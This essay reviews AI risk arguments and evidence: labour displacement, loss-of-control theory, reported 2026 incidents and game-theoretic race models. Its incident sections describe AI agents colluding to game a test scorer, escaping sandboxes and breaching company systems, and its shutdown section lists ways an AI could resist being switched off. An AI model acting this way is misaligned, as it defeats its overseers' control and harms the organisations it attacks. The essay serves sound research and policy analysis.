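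For now, armies consist mostly of people, and past experience suggests that armies will change slowly. A plot of this kind would also be harder in a country whose army and ministries bought their AI from several competing companies. The plotters would need AI that stayed under their control, since a system that turned against its makers would endanger them as much as anyone else.

The three accounts differ on who ends up in charge. After a coup, it is a president, a general or a company's chief executive. Drago and Laine expect a larger group of governments and owners of AI and other valuable assets, who are likely to be human at least for a while and would not need to plot against anyone. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that nobody may be in charge, since people might keep their titles and shares while competition between AI-run companies and states determined what happened. This difference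 affects which remedies would work. Giving many people control of AI would make a coup harder and might weaken the intelligence curse, but it would not stop those people from each handing decisions to AI to keep up with the others.

### Would people really lose their bargaining power?

Some economists cite comparative advantage as a reason to doubt that people would run out of work. Even if AI does everything better than people, it cannot do everything at once while chips are scarce. Suppose a chip can do $100 worth of drug research in an hour, or the bookkeeping that takes a person four hours. A firm would pay a bookkeeper up to $25 an hour to keep the chip free for research. But if chips become so plentiful that an hour of their time is worth only $2, the firm would pay the bookkeeper at most 50 cents an hour. Comparative advantage keeps people useful, but it does not guarantee them a wage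 they can live on, and the government's tax revenue depends on that wage.

New kinds of work may appear, as they have after earlier inventions. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share of income dips during automation and then recovers, settling between about 40 and 67 per cent depending on how many new tasks people get. This is a reason not to treat labour's decline as inevitable. But the recovery depends on people doing the new tasks, and AI that could do nearly all cognitive work might do those too.

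People could also live on what they own. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists proposals for national wealth funds, taxes on computing power, and a tax that AI companies would pay in shares, giving the public part ownership. Individual ownership might protect people better than government payments, which a minister could stop by changing a rule. But shares have value only while courts enforce their owners' rights, and Kulveit and colleagues note that states have often seized property.

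Redistribution raises the same difficulty, because a government able to fund generous payments could also withhold them. It also raises practical problems. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reviews the case for relying more on consumption taxes, which harm investment less than taxes on capital do but generally fall hardest on the poor. Taxing AI directly may reduce the amount of AI there is to tax. In the simulation, when companies responded to a levy by supplying less AI, output fell to about 78 per cent of its untaxed level, and revenue was roughly 5 to 25 per cent lower than it would have been without the response.

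The objection from political theory is that institutions can outlast the interests that produced them. Pensioners pay little tax on wages and do not serve in the army, but democracies spend heavily on them, partly because pensioners vote and partly because younger people expect to grow old. A population without jobs would still have votes, and nearly every official would have unemployed relatives.

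Drago and Laine accept that cultures and governments change slowly, but think that incentives win in the long run because states have to compete. They cite McInnes and colleagues' study of how weapons changed ancient societies. Bronze was scarce, so it gave power to a small elite who fought in chariots. Iron later armed a large part of the population, and power spread more widely. On this view, a democracy that spent its AI income on its people would fall behind a state that spent everything on more AI.

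That pressure works largely through fear of defeat, so nuclear weapons may protect citizens as well as states. If Fearon is right that they keep even a poor country safe from invasion, a nuclear-armed democracy could go on supporting its people even if this made it somewhat less competitive. A country with neither nuclear weapons nor a reliable ally would have less choice. Inertia is therefore a good reason to expect strong democracies to resist the pressure for years, but it gives little reason to think their elections would matter as much if machines replaced all officials, soldiers and taxpayers.

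### What do the jobs figures for 2026 show?

These arguments all begin with AI taking over people's work, and researchers can already look for signs of this. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in their sample rose by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

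Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, while it grew by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81), up from a gap of 15 per cent a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them with it.

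This looks much like the first stage that Drago and Laine described in April 2025, four months before the first version of the payroll study. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that they have not shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they allow for differences in education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT was released, and the gap is wider in their payroll data than in national surveys.

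The Harvard economist David Deming, quoted in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), blames remote work more than AI, because junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles, supports him on the timing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap persists when they control for remote work. They add that by November 2022 young workers in exposed jobs had roughly regained their pre-pandemic relative position, and then fell below it. AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

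In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied unemployment in the summer of 2026, when they thought AI use at work might for the first time be widespread enough to affect new graduates. They used a national household survey to compare graduates aged 22 to 25 with older graduates, with young people without degrees, and with graduates in earlier summers. Unemployment among the recent graduates did not spike. The Greek news site reporter.gr gives the rate as 7.3 per cent, higher than the summer before but within the normal range. When Fairlie and Wu included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one, the rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it did not rise significantly in 2026.

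The two studies can both be right, because a graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and becomes a site manager lowers employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. Other evidence also suggests a change in who gets which jobs more than a general loss of work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear effect on overall employment. It also cites research in which demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24 per cent. EPI's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

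Even if AI caused the whole 19 per cent gap, the state would still need its citizens about as much as before. Workers aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce and pay less tax than older workers, and the payroll study found that firms had mostly changed headcount rather than pay. Better evidence would come from labour's share of national income and the share of government revenue that comes from wages. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and how many major corporate decisions it makes. Drago and Laine's argument would look much stronger if revenue from wages fell sharply in several democracies and they then cut spending on schools and health, even though taxes on AI companies kept total revenue up. It would look weaker if that spending held up for a decade.

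Good employment figures over the next few years would not settle whether AI could leave a state with no need of its citizens. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse shortly before automation is complete.

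## Why might advanced AI escape the control of its makers?

An older argument than gradual disempowerment, in which people willingly hand over their decisions, is that AI systems would resist their makers. It rests on four claims. First, training shapes how an AI system behaves but leaves the goal behind that behaviour unknown. Second, whatever the goal is, the system would usually be more likely to achieve it with more resources, and less likely if somebody switched it off. Third, a system much more capable than people could get those resources and stop anyone from switching it off. Fourth, several developers may build such systems, and a single failure might be enough for people to lose control.

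If all four claims hold, people will probably lose control of a superintelligence unless they learn to align it reliably or decide not to build it. Researchers have tested the claim about training many times, and there is now some evidence about the pursuit of resources. Nobody can properly test the claim about superior capability until a superior system exists.

### Training and hidden goals

In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a system's behaviour and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may be a poor measure of what the developer wants. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect the same targets over and over and never finished the race. A cleverer agent might not avoid this mistake. Rendall and colleagues point out that an AI might recognise what its designers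 want and still follow the objective they gave it.

Developers cannot tell from a good score alone which goal an AI has learned, because different goals can produce the same behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. The agent reliably reached the coin, but when the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the far end. An agent that had learned to seek the coin and one that had learned to reach the end would have earned the same scores during training.

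Moving the coin exposed the problem because the agent did not detect that it was being tested. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier models can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence for an AI system than for an aircraft wing, which behaves the same whether or not an engineer is watching.

An unknown goal isn't necessarily dangerous. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, and developers reward them on thousands of different tasks, which may rule out the strangest goals. Some writers also hope that a superintelligence would adopt the values people would hold if they were impartial and fully rational. Rendall and colleagues answer that philosophers dispute whether intelligent beings would converge on the same moral views, and that a system might understand morality without acting on it.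 The evidence about training gives good reason to think that developers don't know what goals their systems have, but it is a much weaker guide to how bad those goals would be.

### Power as a means to other ends

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that systems with very different goals would share some intermediate ones, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence*. A system for proving theorems and a system for selling shoes could both use more chips, and neither could do its work once switched off. Neither would have to hate people to harm them. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking, who compared humanity to ants whose anthill engineers would flood to build a hydroelectric dam, without any malice toward the ants.

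Rendall and colleagues notice that this resembles neorealism, a theory of international relations. Neorealists hold that states seek power because no world government protects them, so a peaceful democracy and an aggressive dictatorship may both build up their armies. Rendall and colleagues add that governments will probably demand AI that serves their interests, and that systems that don't accumulate power are likely to lose influence to those that do.

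Some realists think states seek only enough power to be safe, while others think they always want more because no state can be sure how much is enough. An AI system might likewise stop once it had a secure supply of chips, or it might keep acquiring them in case of trouble. States are a poor model for present AI systems in one respect, because no authority stands above a state, whereas a company can retrain or delete its models.

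Omohundro's argument applies best to open-ended goals. Companies want agents that can run a project or a business for months, and such agents would have more use for money, access and time than a system that only has to book a flight. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun object that the human drive to dominate comes from evolution and that intelligence alone doesn't produce it. That is a good answer to anyone who expects AI to want power for its own sake, but it doesn't affect Omohundro's argument, which treats power as a means to other goals.

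A bid for power can also fail, which gives a system a reason not to try. Suppose a system would achieve 60 per cent of its goals by cooperating with people, all of them by taking control, and none if it tried to take control and failed. Trying would make sense only if its chance of success were above 60 per cent. If cooperation would achieve 95 per cent of its goals, the chance would have to be above 95 per cent. People are therefore safer if AI systems are weak or have goals close to human ones, but only the second protection would last as the systems became stronger. A badly misaligned system might cooperate for years only because it had no good alternative.

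### Consciousness and the off switch

Whether an AI is conscious has little bearing on whether it could defeat people, though it would matter a great deal to how people ought to treat it. A chess program can trap an opponent's king without, as far as anybody knows, feeling anything. Rendall and colleagues make the same point about AI in general. Developers train these systems to carry out increasingly complex strategies, and a strategy can work whether or not the system experiences anything.

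Rendall and colleagues also dispute the common answer that people can always pull the plug. They argue that a superintelligence would have a strong incentive to prevent this, since being switched off would defeat almost any goal. It might copy itself to other computers, break into critical systems to gain bargaining power, or persuade people to leave it running. They quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could offer its code to foreign governments that have little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world.

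Some of this would be hard to do. A computer virus can run on an ordinary laptop, but a frontier model needs racks of specialised chips and plenty of electricity, which somebody might notice and could cut off. Persuasion looks like a more serious problem. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI could already outdo skilled human persuaders, although an engineer whose job is to refuse is harder to persuade than a member of the public.

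If a superintelligence expected people to switch it off, each side might have a reason to strike first even though both would rather cooperate. Rendall and colleagues recognise this as another security dilemma. They think people could stop such a system only before it reached superintelligence, and compare later attempts to small children trying to control an adult. But developers, unlike those children, design their models, can read records of the models' reasoning, and can run the same situation a hundred times with small changes. The least certain part of the argument is whether these advantages would be enough against a system far cleverer than its developers.

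The number of developers matters too. If five of them each have a 5 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one will is about 23 per cent. If they all use the same methods, they may succeed or fail together, and the figure could be close to 5 per cent. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could afford to train a frontier model today, but more developers may be able to as better methods reduce the computing power required, and competition may make some of them careless.

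### Loss of control as a security problem

Security analysts have taken up the argument only recently. In 2025, RAND's Jim Mitre presented five problems to the Senate, including wonder weapons, systemic shifts and "artificial entities with agency". By the last he meant AI that acts so independently that governments have to treat it as another player in world politics. Such AI is awkward for security agencies, which usually respond to an attack by working out who ordered it and threatening something that person values.

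Hendrycks and colleagues treat loss of control as a threat to national security, alongside rival states and terrorists. They describe three ways it could happen. Society could come to depend on AI so heavily that switching it off would do too much harm. A single person could release a capable agent without safeguards. Somebody did release ChaosGPT this way, with instructions to cause harm, but it was too weak to achieve anything. Automated AI research could also advance faster than the measures meant to keep it safe.

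Hendrycks and colleagues, who include Meta's Alexandr Wang, worry about automated research partly because people could not test its later stages on a large scale without risking the disaster they were trying to prevent. The group writes that losing control is "highly likely and the default" if developers let AI conduct all the research at full speed.

In September 2025, about 80 people from government, industry and research institutes met at the US Capitol to discuss AGI. The organisers' report, *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), says participants traced loss of control to the same qualities that make AI valuable, above all its growing autonomy. Officials would be looking for a single error, but a failure might be a long pattern of behaviour that is hard to detect or interrupt. Participants wanted the government to plan and rehearse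 for such cases. The Future of Life Institute, which paid for the meeting, has campaigned for a pause in AI development, so the participants may have been more worried than a typical group of officials.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing, with its normal safeguards reduced, how well several of its models could attack software. Agents that were supposed to work alone and offline reached the internet, communicated with one another and broke into OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that AI agents could now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

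OpenAI let two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days at the company studying what the agents had done, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat in the test, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. In their written reasoning, they most often said they were trying to find out how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

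The agents gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI found that many already had an answer its scorer would have accepted, but they had read online about a stricter version of the scorer and continued the attack for days to satisfy it. Training had probably encouraged this. Cheating had earned rewards in an earlier training run, and the agents rarely gave up on a task even when it seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed.

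Some agents set aside their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might help the group. This is the clearest real case so far of what Omohundro predicted, although the agents were gathering access for a test that would soon end. Others refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Another had doubts but went ahead after a fellow agent posted permission and a deadline, so agents with some sense of right and wrong could evidently still lead one another to do wrong.

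In this case OpenAI was able to shut the AI down but was slow to recognise that it needed to. It stopped the tests and locked away the model mainly responsible, but its security alert came only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. One of OpenAI's teams had seen warning signs in late May.

The news led Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. One model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Another published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The third concluded that its target was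 real and stopped.

Anthropic at first judged these incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had written that everything they saw was simulated. In a later assessment, it withdrew that judgement and disclosed a fourth incident. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and were reckless about possible harm. When researchers reran the case of the harmful software with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, mostly went ahead anyway and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The third model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring, because it carried on in most of the reruns. Anthropic admits that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed from what it had written.

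The UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident in August. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, and this time the testers had deliberately given it access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges.

These cases support the claim that training can produce tendencies nobody intended or noticed. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The cases are less representative of ordinary use, because the companies had told the models to hack something and had removed safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI found that its normal product settings could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems in such a test. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other incident as serious, though it relied partly on Claude for the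 search.

These incidents provide little evidence about superintelligence. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task or of attempts to evade oversight, and in the OpenAI case people regained control within days of noticing. None of the systems fought a determined effort to shut it down, so the incidents don't show whether a stronger one would win. A system capable of hiding its aims until it was strong enough would not produce small incidents first. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

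### Are alignment methods improving?

Some evidence suggests that newer models are less likely to act harmfully. When Anthropic simulated the conditions of its incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to do serious harm about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. On a separate test, Anthropic's newest models were also the least likely to explain away inconvenient evidence, and additional alignment training reduced this tendency further. But in the simulation, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to say how they would behave with real targets.

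Researchers are also learning what causes the problem. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks in which cheating could earn rewards. In simulations, the model attacked other organisations' systems, tampered with its own rewards and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of the company's public models. If rewarded cheating causes much of the harm, developers can reduce that harm by fixing the tasks. Anthropic had been creating new training tasks faster than it could check them. In spring 2026 it froze changes to its tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of them for faults.

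AI may be able to help correct alignment failures. Anthropic reports encouraging results from having Claude devise corrections, but the failures were narrower than those in real products, and the company did not test whether the corrections last through extensive further training.

Better safety methods do not guarantee lower risk if the systems become more capable at the same time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Reducing the failure rate in a simulation from 80 per cent to 30 per cent is a clear improvement, but a 30 per cent failure rate would be intolerable in a system that ran a power grid.

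### Yudkowsky and Soares against the sceptics

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the most pessimistic version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that any superintelligence built with methods like today's will kill everyone, and they therefore want governments to prohibit building one.

Yudkowsky and Soares stress that developers grow AI systems without understanding what they are growing. Their main comparison is with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar and sex because both helped them pass on their genes. People then invented artificial sweeteners and contraceptives. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to satisfy whatever training has given it in ways that are just as unexpected, and that humans would not survive. They also argue that an alignment method has to work on the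 first system able to overpower its makers, because nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

The philosopher William MacAskill objects that the book wrongly infers catastrophic misalignment from imperfect alignment. A system might sometimes do things its developers dislike without aiming to take over. Developers also have more influence than evolution had, since they can examine what they have made, choose new training data and try again. In the earlier example, the system that achieved 95 per cent of its goals by cooperating was imperfectly aligned but had little reason to rebel. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a superintelligence would succeed nearly every time, so even a small gain would justify trying. MacAskill's objection is therefore strongest if systems also give weight to human permission, or if they remain weak enough to fail.

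Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, and David Thorstad, who doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion, dispute the idea that people will have only one chance to learn how to control advanced AI. If AI improves gradually, people can learn from the failures of weaker systems, as engineers learned from early boilers that burst. The incidents of 2026 are failures of that kind, and OpenAI and Anthropic changed their training and monitoring afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a fix for a weaker system may not work on one that can overpower people, because the stronger system has options the weaker one lacked.

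The dispute is mostly about whether lessons learned on weak systems will apply to strong ones. The improvement between Mythos 5 and its successors shows that lessons can carry over from one model to the next, but not that they will across a much larger gap. Yudkowsky and Soares are far more certain than this evidence justifies, and so are people who dismiss the danger altogether. Rose Hadshar, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded that it was hard to be "extremely confident" in either direction. Incidents since then have made misaligned behaviour in real systems much harder to deny, but they provide little evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

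### How likely do researchers think a catastrophe is?

The research group AI Impacts put this question to AI researchers in late 2023, in the survey by Katja Grace and colleagues mentioned earlier. It contacted people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and about 15 per cent of those reached replied. Each respondent answered only some of the questions, in randomly assigned wording. Depending on the wording, 38 to 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

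The median estimate in one group was a 5 per cent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. In another group, the median was a 10 per cent chance that this would happen because people could not control AI. The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely. Mentioning a particular cause seems to have raised people's estimates, which suggests that few of them had a firm figure in mind.

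In the same survey, according to Rendall and colleagues, 40 per cent of researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply, however, and knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects. The answers are also three years old and predate the recent incidents.

People with good forecasting records have been less worried than AI experts. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap. But superforecasters earn their reputations on questions that resolve within a few years, and neither group has a track record on extinction risks.

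Even the lowest of these figures is high compared with the risk limit set for the first atomic test. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that the physicist Arthur Compton put the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. The superforecasters' estimate for AI is more than 1,000 times that, and the researchers' 5 per cent is more than 16,000 times. Compton's colleagues could at least calculate their risk from known physics before the test.

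## Does a race between states make war and loss of control more likely?

The danger from AI depends partly on how careful its developers are, and rivals give each other reasons to be less careful. If one laboratory spends an extra six months testing a model, a competitor that skips the tests may finish first. A race between states could also lead to war, because a government that expects to lose may attack while it still can.

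### How a race can reduce safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how a race could make developers careless. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

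Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win by choosing one just below 0.4. It would then have a nearly 40 per cent chance of success, which it prefers to certain defeat. The leader foresees this, so it lowers its own safety level until the follower has nothing to gain by going lower. That happens at 0.1, where the follower would have to abandon every precaution to win and would then be certain to cause a disaster. The leader therefore wins the race, but with a 90 per cent chance of causing a disaster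 itself.

In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is therefore:

| Lead | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0% |

The follower never wins in any of these cases, but the closer it is, the more risk the leader takes.

Armstrong and colleagues also draw the teams' capabilities at random and compare three levels of information. If capabilities range from 0 to 2, so that skill can matter more than precautions, their formulas give these average chances of disaster:

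| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity of 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity of 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity of 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams and more enmity both increase the danger, and so, more surprisingly, does more information. Teams that know they are evenly matched undercut each other on safety, whereas a team that knows nothing can't tell whether dropping a precaution would change the result. However, if teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams gamble on safety and a weak team rarely beats many competitors. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build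 trust.

These percentages are not forecasts. Nobody can measure the enmity between Washington and Beijing on a scale from 0 to 1, and no real developer can choose total safety. In the model, a disaster is also no worse than defeat for the most hostile rivals, although a real disaster could kill everybody.

### What a shared catastrophe changes

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the rivalry between the United States and China as a series of games. He begins with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if they both cooperated. In this game, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both countries sabotage each other.

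Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated rounds is particularly discouraging, because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish a cheat later. He finds that the two countries could have reason to cooperate on non-proliferation only when he adds dangers that accumulate and threaten both, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of AI to others.

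*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) explains how a shared danger can have this effect. It extends the model in *Racing to the Precipice* by letting the cost of losing control, C, exceed the benefit of winning. Each state either races, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pauses to make its AI safe.

A simplified version with two equal states shows what happens. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 0. A state that races always beats one that pauses. If both race or both pause, each has an even chance of winning. A state can then expect these payoffs:

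| This state | Its rival | If C is 1 | If C is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Races | Races | 0.28 | −0.33 |
| Pauses | Races | −0.15 | −0.75 |

If C is 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, and both end up with 0.28 when they could have had 0.50 if both had paused. If C is 5, each state does best by matching its rival, pausing if the rival pauses and racing if it races, which game theorists call a trust dilemma. The first situation gives way to the second when C is about 2.3. Above that value, fear of catastrophe still does not end the race by itself, but each state would stop if it could be sure the other had stopped.

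In the full model, states can be unequal and the result of the race is uncertain. Roussel and colleagues find that if C is high enough, each state pauses whatever the other does. In another case, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. Racing is most tempting when the states are nearly level. A pause is easier to sustain if the prize for winning is smaller or if there is moderate uncertainty about whether racing would bring victory.

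C depends on what governments believe, since nobody has observed such a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues think concern is growing, and cite polling in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But a government can ignore the public, and the Trump administration has dismissed calls for a slowdown. The Roussel paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

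### The triple risk and the Manhattan Trap

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would expose a country to three risks at once: losing to its rival, provoking a war, and, along with everyone else, losing control of the AI. Going faster directly reduces only the first risk, and the rival may respond by going faster too.

They think a race would make loss of control more likely by leaving less time to solve alignment and by drawing money and researchers away from safety. It would also make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety, and its secrecy would limit public debate. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind, in the spirit of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In the example above, such officials would treat C as small.

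Reducing one of the three risks can also increase another. A long lead gives the leading country time for safety work but frightens its rival. In a close race, the rival can still hope to win, so it is less tempted to attack, but both countries are under pressure to cut corners on safety. A government that lets its lead shrink might therefore reduce the risk of war but increase the risk of losing control of AI.

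People who favor a race to superintelligence assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to survive. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that they make racing self-defeating.

If an American project would put China at America's mercy, China would have good reason to attack. The United States could avoid an attack only if China did not understand the danger, did not know about the project, or expected to win the race. If China did not understand the danger, there would be little reason to race against it. The project would be hard to hide because it would need so much power and so many chips and researchers. If China expected to win, the race would have to be so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety. If China could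 steal the research, the American lead would disappear. Otherwise, China would have more reason to use force.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that a decisive advantage would require AI to improve faster than rivals could copy it. Such rapid improvement would leave little time to develop new ways of controlling the AI, and losing control of a system able to defeat any army would be disastrous. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge could use it for the kind of coup described earlier, and an American victory might end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

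One argument is that superintelligence presents states with a trust dilemma. In an illustration with two states, each gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

The argument works well against anyone who thinks the power superintelligence would bring is enough to justify racing, because that same power makes it dangerous. But it does not show that a country should stop if its rival might continue. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which racing is rational. The United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it estimates a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, after which either China loses control or the United States is in China's power. A state that cares only about its own survival regards all these outcomes as equally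 bad, so it takes the 10 per cent risk.

Fairly small changes reverse this result. If racing also brought an independent 15 per cent chance of an equally disastrous war, the total risk would be 23.5 per cent, and holding back would be safer. Holding back would also be safer if an agreement cut the chance of China building superintelligence to 5 per cent. Whether racing is self-defeating therefore depends on probabilities that nobody knows, and on whether each country could check that the other was keeping to an agreement. Katzke and Futerman expect checks to work because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contributed to the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, think that military and civilian AI are too closely connected for traditional inspections.

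Katzke and Futerman's assumptions about speed also weaken their argument about war. China might have no time to attack if AI leapt ahead in a few weeks, and it might be able to catch up without attacking if progress were slow enough to give clear warning. They reply that China could act earlier, when it saw the project being prepared, but its leaders would then have to risk a nuclear war over something that might never work. The Manhattan Trap therefore makes a strong case for seeking an agreement but a weaker case for stopping without an agreement. It has little bearing on governments that want better drones or faster economic growth and do not expect to dominate other countries. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

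### How a race could lead to war

States have gone to war because they feared a rival was about to become much stronger. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that AI would cause such a preventive war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so officials may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis rather than accept Soviet missiles near its coast. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

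Katzke and Futerman suggest that an attacker might also hope to keep the fighting limited, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons and betting that its victim would not risk a full nuclear exchange. They cite a war game about AI development in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. War games are useful for finding possibilities, but the players do not risk their own cities, and the designers decide how powerful the AI is.

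A mistaken belief about AI could lead a state to launch a preventive attack. James Fearon's argument that superintelligence could not reliably disarm a nuclear power is reassuring only if leaders believe it. Karl Mueller points out in the RAND collection that a leader who believed a rival was close to being able to launch a disarming strike might attack to prevent it, even if such a strike was technically impossible. AI also makes it harder to judge which state is stronger. Two governments could both expect to win a war, and one might not know that its enemy had already broken into its military networks.

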